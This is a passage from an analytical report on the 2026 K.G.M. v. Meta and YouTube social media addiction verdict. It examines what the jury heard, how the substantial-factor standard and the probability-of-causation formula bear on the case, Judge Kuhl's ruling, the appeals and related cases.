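The distinction has a basis in the research, since many scientists prefer the term "problematic use" for the same reason. But Mosseri's definition left out loss of control and disruption to a person's life, which theirs includes. Someone can spend too much of a weekend watching a Netflix series without having either problem.

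Lembke said Meta's documents used "Problematic Internet Use" as a synonym for addiction, and that the company was working hard to avoid the word "addiction". Béjar said that when he returned to Instagram in 2019, a colleague told him staff couldn't talk about the company's research on addiction, which had been given a new name. Elena Davis, a research manager and Meta witness, described presenting work in 2018 that proposed changing the "addiction narrative" to distinguish social media from drugs.

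A change of vocabulary is ambiguous evidence, because a company might adopt the scientific term for its accuracy or because "addiction" looks terrible in court. If jurors believed Béjar's claim that employees who worked on the subject attracted unwelcome attention from executives, that would be much more damaging than the new name.

Mosseri's concession probably helped Kaley more on knowledge than on causation, because it made it difficult for Meta to say that it had never heard of the problem. In the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg testimony looms in social media addiction trial* (2026), Anne Mitchell, a lawyer following the case, said that a company that admits problematic use is only arguing about degrees of harm. Mitchell's claim goes slightly too far, because people can use a product too much without becoming ill.

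In Los Angeles, Schmidt acknowledged that many mental health professionals believe social media addiction can exist. But on the day that trial opened, Meta's lawyer in New Mexico denied this to another jury, saying that social media addiction "is not a thing".

### How much of the scientific dispute jurors heard

Jurors knew that the diagnosis was in dispute. Schmidt told them in his opening statement that some researchers don't believe in social media addiction and others think it is the wrong name for heavy use. Defence lawyers repeatedly pointed out that DSM-5 doesn't list it and that nobody had diagnosed Kaley before the litigation. Burke, a witness for Kaley, agreed that it isn't a recognised diagnosis. Bagot answered that the American Psychiatric Association recognises social media addiction in its other publications. That fairly describes what the association tells the public, but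 it could leave a juror thinking that the addiction's absence from DSM-5 was a technicality.

It is much less clear whether jurors heard about the null findings. Press accounts don't mention the Manchester study, the work of Orben and Przybylski, or Ferguson's meta-analysis of experiments. Mekelburg and Spoto reported on 9 March that Meta's lawyers planned to present research on social media safety, but didn't specify which research. Davis did contest the addiction claims in work from 2018, but addiction is a separate question from whether social media makes teenagers depressed.

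The press accounts don't mention the National Academies report either. The companies had cited it before trial and may well have raised it in cross-examination without reporters covering it, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

Li brought up Bagot's 2020 remark about YouTube in his closing argument, so jurors heard at least one of the experts' earlier cautions. The accounts don't show whether anyone confronted Bagot with the cautious 2024 paper she co-wrote. The companies had relied heavily on Telzer's cautious interviews in trying to exclude her, but the interviews would have had little use at trial if she didn't testify.

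A study favourable to Kaley appeared on 11 February, during the trial. It used ABCD data and linked problematic social media use to higher odds of later depressive problems, suicidal behaviour and poor sleep, among other outcomes. Bagot told jurors about links in the ABCD Study between social media addiction and a range of psychological illnesses, but it isn't clear whether she cited this paper. The reports also don't show whether anyone explained to the jury, as the researchers would have, that two things can be linked without one causing the other.

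Judging by news reports, the companies fought the case mainly over Kaley's life and the word "addiction". That may have been sensible, because a recording of a mother screaming is easier to grasp than a correlation of 0.1, and Meta could win if Instagram hadn't harmed Kaley, even if it had harmed other people. But if those reports are representative, the jury heard relatively little of the dispute that has occupied researchers for a decade.

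Kuhl's control of the evidence also affected what jurors knew about Kaley. Schmidt wanted to show them a 2024 housing application on which she had listed childhood traumas but not social media addiction. Kuhl thought Kaley had exaggerated on the form to get housing, and Schmidt withdrew his request. The omission would have proved little, because few people would list an addiction when a form asks about traumatic events.

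### What the jurors asked and said

The jurors' questions during deliberations went beyond the companies' conduct. On 17 March they asked to rehear testimony about gaps in YouTube's data on Kaley and to review an audio clip that Meta had highlighted in its closing argument, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors revisit defense evidence in social media addiction trial deliberations* (2026). KFI AM 640 reported that the testimony concerned deleted accounts and that the recording related to Kaley's father. Jurors also asked about Instagram's features and one of Meta's experts, according to Yuan's *Jury in Calif. social media trial asks about Instagram features, YouTube data* (2026).

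The request about deleted accounts was a good one because YouTube's figures could understate Kaley's use if the company no longer had data from some of the accounts she used as a child. The recording suggests that at least some jurors took the family explanation seriously, but a question shows only what jurors wanted to check.

Two jurors spoke to reporters after the verdict and gave only their first names. Matthew, the foreman, said "all the evidence combined" had decided the case, not any single piece. Victoria said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had changed his testimony a couple of times, which "didn't sit well with us" (Baehr, 2026, *Jurors cite combined evidence, question Zuckerberg testimony in social media addiction trial*). Matthew said the deliberations were long because of the amount of evidence they had to go through (The Standard, *He's the guru juror says Zuckerberg's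 testimony sealed Meta's fate*).

Zuckerberg's credibility is relevant to what Meta knew and whether it acted with malice, but it has almost no bearing on whether Instagram worsened a child's depression. Jurors who distrusted him may still have been less willing to believe Meta on that question. In Baehr's account, neither juror explains which medical witness they believed or what persuaded them that the platforms had harmed Kaley.

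## What the verdict decides about causation

The wording of the verdict forms is the best guide to what the jury decided, because the two jurors who spoke to reporters did not explain how it had reasoned about the cause of Kaley's illness. For each company, two of the seven questions were about cause. Jurors decided whether the company's negligence and, separately, its failure to warn were each "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." A yes to either question was enough for damages.

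### The questions and the standard of proof

California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider more than a remote or trivial contributor to the harm. Kaley therefore did not have to prove that social media was the cause of her struggles, as PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* points out.

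Under an optional sentence in the jury instructions, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Sonia Krishna, the companies' psychiatrist, testified that Kaley's mental health would have been the same without the platforms. A juror who believed that should have answered no, so the ten who answered yes presumably rejected it. They could still have accepted nearly everything else the defence said about Kaley's family, schooling and genes.

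Kaley had to persuade jurors that each answer was more likely to be yes than no. A juror who thought there was a 55% chance that Instagram's design had contributed to her harm had to vote yes. The stricter "clear and convincing" standard applied only to whether the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, not to causation.

Kaley needed nine of the 12 jurors' votes and got ten. That vote doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, because ten barely persuaded jurors would have produced the same count as ten certain ones. If two of the ten had voted the other way, the jury could not have returned a verdict, but the research on teenage depression would have been the same.

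The Los Angeles Superior Court's questions did not cover whether social media harms adolescents in general, how many it harms, or whether social media addiction is a disorder. The closest was the third question, which was whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram's design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, "when used by a minor". That includes minors other than Kaley. But something can be dangerous without harming most of the people who use it. For example, an unfenced swimming pool is dangerous to small children, even though nearly all who visit are unharmed.

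That question's wording was also mostly standard. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability* (2023), a model form for failure-to-warn cases, has almost the same question with a blank for the product. The two questions on negligence closely follow another model form, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025). Nobody designed these questions to settle a scientific dispute. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) describes the case as applying an old legal principle, the duty to act reasonably, to an everyday use of technology.

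The forms didn't define "harm" either. Calvert writes that the damages covered emotional distress, anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia, but jurors entered a single sum for all of these. MediaPost reports that Judge Kuhl referred to "plaintiff's harms (including social media addiction)" in her June ruling on the verdict. One juror could therefore have voted yes because Kaley had lost control of her use, and another because Instagram had deepened her depression. We can't tell from the verdict whether the jury thought either platform had caused her depression in the first place.

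The jury's division of responsibility, 70% to Meta and 30% to YouTube, compares only the two companies. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* attributes the split to Instagram's larger role, which is a reasonable reading, but the 70% figure doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70% of Kaley's illness. The Los Angeles Superior Court's damages form had one line for each company and required the percentages to add up to 100. It had no line for her parents, the pupils who bullied her, TikTok or Snapchat. Jurors who blamed the two platforms for only a tenth of her distress could have divided that tenth in the same way.

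### From a group's risk to one person's illness

Jurors had to decide about Kaley, but most of the research compares groups. Epidemiologists have a simple formula for moving from one to the other. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers who use social media less often become depressed, as do 135 of every 1,000 frequent users. The relative risk (RR) is the risk among people with an exposure divided by the risk among people without it, which in this case is 1.35. If frequent use caused the whole difference, 35 of the 135 depressed frequent users would have stayed well without it. The chance that a depressed frequent user picked at random is one of those 35 is about 26%. In general:

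probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

An exposure with a relative risk (RR) of 2 doubles the risk, so it accounts for 50% of the cases among the people exposed to it. Some American courts have therefore treated a doubled risk as the point at which group statistics alone could show that an exposure more likely than not caused a plaintiff's illness.

The table applies the formula to several studies described in earlier sections, as if each had found a purely causal effect.

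| Finding | RR | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sadness among frequent users in the CDC's school survey | 1.35 | 26% |
| High depressive symptoms with over two hours' daily use, compared with under one hour, in Melbourne | About 1.3 | About 22% |
| Suicidal behaviour among American children whose addictive use of social media was increasing | 2.14 | 53% |
| Suicidal behaviour among those whose addictive use reached a high peak | 2.39 | 58% |
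| Depression among British girls who used social media for over five hours a day | 3 | 67% |

It would be unsound for Meta to argue from the first row that the odds were nearly three to one against Kaley, or for her lawyers to argue from the last that they were two to one in her favour, on the grounds that she had once used Instagram for 16 hours in a day.

The formula works only if the RR measures cause and effect. If sad teenagers scroll more but scrolling does nothing to them, the true RR is 1 and the probability is zero, whatever the survey found. Random errors in teenagers' estimates of their own use can make a real effect look smaller, and the formula then gives too low a probability. The margin of error for the CDC's figure gives a range of 19% to 32%, which accounts only for chance, not for confounding or reverse causation.

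The formula also averages over people who may be very different. Suppose every teenager has a 10% risk of depression without social media. Frequent use doesn't change the risk for nine teenagers in ten, but raises it to 45% for the tenth. Among 1,000 frequent users, 90 of the 900 resilient ones and 45 of the 100 sensitive ones become depressed. That makes 135 cases and an RR of 1.35, as before. The probability of causation is still 26% on average across these cases, but it is zero for the resilient teenagers and 78% for the sensitive ones.

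This helps Kaley only if she belonged to the sensitive group. Her lawyers could point to her compulsive checking and to Meta's own survey suggesting that children who had been through trauma were more vulnerable. But trauma also makes depression more likely in children who never use social media. If the risk for a child like Kaley was already 40% and social media raised it to 45%, the probability of causation would be only 11%.

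Jurors also knew much more about Kaley than that she was a heavy user who became depressed. We can treat the 26% as a starting point and adjust it as evidence comes in. A probability of 26% is the same as odds of 35 to 100. If jurors learn something that is three times as likely to be true of someone social media harmed as of someone it didn't harm, the odds rise to 105 to 100, or just over 51%. The therapist's note that Kaley broke down over unfiltered pictures of herself could raise the odds. Session notes full of family problems and bullying at school, with few mentions of social media, could lower them. No study can determine how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, so the jurors had to judge that themselves.

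The formula doesn't cover claims that social media made an existing condition worse. Suppose researchers count anyone who scores 15 or more on a questionnaire as depressed, and a girl who would have scored 20 without Instagram scores 26 with it. She is depressed either way, so she doesn't add to the RR, even though Instagram made her 6 points worse. The formula can also miss a girl who becomes ill at 13 instead of 16, if researchers check only once, when she is 18. Kaley's lawyer Mark Lanier argued in closing that addiction had worsened whatever problems she already had. Even if the formula is correct about new cases of depression, it doesn't test that argument.

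Another difficulty for Kaley is that the studies compare heavier use with lighter use, but question 2 was about negligence. A careful company might still have run Instagram, and Kaley might still have used it a lot, so the right comparison is between the Instagram she had and one with a reasonable design. For question 7, the comparison is with an Instagram that carried an adequate warning. Nobody has measured the RR for either comparison, and it could be well below the RR for heavy use.

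The formula therefore can neither refute nor support the verdict, but it shows that none of the modest associations found in general surveys would have been enough for Kaley's case without evidence about her own life.

### What follows from the jury's finding

The verdict does not settle the science, though some people will conclude that it does. Ten jurors found that the companies' negligence had harmed Kaley. They may have been right, but they only had to find this slightly more likely than not, and they heard one set of witnesses, a few of whom had time to explain research. Another jury could hear the same experts and decide the other way.

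If the jury was right, the design of these platforms can harm a young person, since it harmed Kaley. That is general causation in the narrow sense Kuhl used, which requires harm only in some subset of people. But the verdict isn't new evidence of general causation, because jurors reached their conclusion about Kaley partly by believing Lembke's and Bagot's testimony about what social media can do. Citing the verdict to support that testimony would count the same testimony twice.

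The argument fails at its last premise, that whatever harmed Kaley harms adolescents in general. A jury could correctly find that penicillin killed a patient who was allergic to it, and doctors would still be right to prescribe it to nearly everyone else. Kaley was on YouTube at 6, had 15 Instagram accounts by about 12 and lived in a turbulent home. Someone who knew exactly what Instagram did to her would still know little about how it affects a 15-year-old who opened her first account at 13 and looks at it on the bus.

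A jury can decide what happened to one person before researchers agree about the average effect of social media on teenagers, so unsettled science doesn't make the verdict baseless. Researchers do disagree about whether it makes them depressed and by how much. But they disagree mostly about effects on teenagers as a whole, and those could be close to zero while a minority suffers badly. Courts also can't wait for agreement, for the reason the appeal court gave in *Garner*.

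The argument also assumes that the verdict rested only on the disputed research. But jurors had Kaley's testimony, videos and medical records too, and they heard all three clinicians who had treated her say that social media had played some part. That evidence has weaknesses, but resolving the dispute over averages wouldn't fix them.

Some critics of the verdict rely on facts that are compatible with it. Calvert quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial which noted that Kaley had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, that such abuse can increase vulnerability to mental illness, and that most children who use social media have no severe problems. But the abuse could have made Kaley easier to harm, and a product that leaves most children unhurt can still hurt some. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta's response that teenagers' mental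 health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app. It is complex, but the jury didn't have to find that one app was the only cause.

Critics have a stronger argument against the YouTube finding in particular, because the evidence that YouTube harmed Kaley was thin. The general research mostly wasn't about YouTube, Kaley's use had peaked at age 8, and Bagot had to rely on her theory that YouTube had led Kaley to other apps. Someone could reasonably accept the finding against Meta and doubt the one against YouTube, although the same ten jurors agreed on both.

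### Kuhl's ruling of 9 June

After the trial, the companies asked Kuhl to enter judgment for them despite the verdict or order a new trial. She refused both on 9 June 2026. According to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the firms representing Kaley, Kuhl held that the evidence was "sufficient to support a finding that Instagram design features were a substantial factor" in Kaley's harms.

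Kuhl had to apply a different test to each request. A judge deciding whether to override a verdict must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that won. She can't weigh witnesses against each other or decide whom she believes. She asks only whether there was "substantial evidence" for the jury's answer, meaning enough for a reasonable person to reach it. Evidence can meet this test without being plentiful or outweighing the other side's evidence. If the jury had found for Meta, Kuhl could have upheld that verdict on the same evidence.

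A California judge has more freedom when ruling on a request for a new trial. If the losing side argues that the evidence was insufficient, she weighs it herself, and may disbelieve witnesses and draw her own conclusions. But she can order a new trial on that ground only if she is convinced that the jury clearly should have decided differently. If she would have voted for Meta only narrowly, she would still have to let the verdict stand.

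Kuhl's refusal to grant a new trial is therefore a little more informative than her refusal to override the verdict. If the companies made that argument, her refusal implies that she did not think the jury had clearly got the answer wrong, though she might have voted differently herself. The companies seem to have disputed causation in some form, because The Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* reports that she rejected each of their arguments on it.

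The judge's sentences can sound like her own findings when people quote them without their opening words. She wrote that Kaley "presented a case" that her harms "flowed directly from that design architecture" of YouTube. Her sentence about Instagram's design features harming Kaley regardless of content begins "There was substantial evidence that". MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) describes her as finding "ample evidence" for the verdict, which goes further than the legal test required.

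Part of the ruling was about law, not evidence. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Kuhl said Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices, and that the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content. Courts generally presume that jurors follow their instructions. Trials couldn't work without that presumption, but it isn't evidence that ten jurors separated the effects of scrolling from the effects of the content Kaley saw, which researchers haven't been able to do.

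### What the appeals can decide

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. These notices only start the process, and ABC News reported that YouTube's lawyers would give their arguments in later filings. In early November, Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) still reported the $6 million award as the outcome of Kaley's case. California civil appeals commonly take more than a year, so a decision before 2027 would be unusually quick.

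The companies can also challenge the earlier rulings that allowed the case to reach a jury, as Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* points out. Eric Goldman, the Santa Clara law professor who considers the line between design and content illusory, told the outlet that the trials could "get entirely vaporized".

The table sets out issues the appeal court could decide, based on what the companies argued before, during and after the trial.

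| Issue | If the companies won | What it would say about the science |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the features | Kaley could lose even if the features harmed her | Nothing |
| The instructions on design and content were wrong | Probably a new trial | Nothing |
| Kuhl should have excluded some of the experts | A new trial, or judgment for the companies if too little evidence remained | Those experts' reasoning was too unreliable for a court |
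| The evidence of causation was insufficient | Judgment for the company concerned | No reasonable jury could have found, on this evidence, that its negligence harmed Kaley |
| No warning would have made a difference | The failure-to-warn finding would fall, but the negligence finding could survive | Nothing about teenagers other than Kaley |

An appeal ruling that the evidence was insufficient would come closest to judging the science. But the appeal court would apply the same generous test that Kuhl applied when she refused to override the verdict. It would normally work from the trial record, without hearing witnesses again or considering new research. The Bradford trial of limits on social media is due to end in May 2027. Whether it finds a large effect on anxiety or none, the result should not affect whether Kaley's jury had enough evidence in March 2026.

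The companies' best factual argument may be about warnings. According to LexBlog, they said that no warning could have changed Kaley's use of social media, because she kept watching for the content and the platform, not for the "scroll mechanism". Her own case supports this argument, because if she was addicted and couldn't keep to the limits she set for herself, an on-screen warning would probably not have stopped her. A warning could more plausibly have worked on her mother, who said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the harms. People often overestimate what they would have done with better information, but the jury was entitled to believe her.

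An appeals court's published opinion could bind trial judges in thousands of other cases on a point of law, such as what Section 230 covers. The next plaintiff would still have to prove, with evidence about her own life, that Instagram had harmed her.

### The other cases

The second Los Angeles trial could have tested whether the causal argument worked for other plaintiffs. S.J. and K.D.B., the two teenagers whose cases Kuhl had combined, said heavy use of Snapchat and other platforms had caused and contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But Meta settled on 30 October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled on 2 November.

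Those settlements provide no evidence about causation. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would be expensive, or because it doesn't want jurors to read its emails. After Snap settled, Lanier told CBS News in *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) that he believed the jury would have found the companies' conduct "reprehensible", which concerns how the companies behaved rather than what made two teenagers ill.

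Even a long run of verdicts would be a poor way to estimate how many teenagers social media harms. The plaintiffs are people who believe it harmed them, the courts and lawyers choose which of their cases go first, and some of those cases then settle. Ten straight wins for Kaley's side would mainly have shown that it was good at winning the cases that reached a jury.

The Breathitt County school district's federal case also settled, but it produced a ruling on causation. The companies had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case in their favour without a jury, arguing in part that the district couldn't prove they had caused its losses. She refused on 9 February 2026 in the *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

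Kentucky also uses a substantial-factor test. The defendant's conduct "need not be the sole cause or even the primary cause", but jurors must be able to infer that it was a probable cause, not just a possible one. The companies objected that much of the district's evidence concerned smartphones or social media in general. Gonzalez Rogers found that the district had offered evidence about each platform, and that a jury could reasonably infer the rest. Like Kuhl, she was deciding what a jury could conclude, and she had to read the evidence in the district's favour.

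The causal question in her court was narrower than the one Kaley's jury answered. Her view of Section 230 and the First Amendment kept the district from basing its claims on endless feeds, the timing of notifications or algorithms that promote addictive use. It had to blame things like weak age checks, poor parental controls, the lack of optional limits on use, and obstacles to deleting an account. Almost none of the research on depression examines those features. A jury would have had to infer that better parental controls would reduce compulsive use among Breathitt's pupils, and that this would save the schools time and money.

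New Mexico's case against Meta came closest to a finding about young people in general. The March verdict was about consumer protection, and news reports differ on what the jury found. According to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, it found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. ABC News reported that the jury found Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. Both accounts imply some harm, but a jury can find that a company concealed a danger without establishing how many children were hurt, and harm to safety covers more than depression.

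In August the judge in that case went further, ruling that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordering it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge likened Meta's platforms to factories.

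That is a claim about a whole population, unlike anything on the Los Angeles forms. It appears to conflict with the National Academies committee, which had found too little evidence of an effect at the population level. But a judge has to decide a case on the evidence the parties bring, even where a committee could say that nobody knows yet. "Helped fuel" also doesn't specify how large the contribution was. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how New Mexico's teenagers would have fared without Instagram and Facebook, and they haven't been able to determine that for the country as a whole from national studies.
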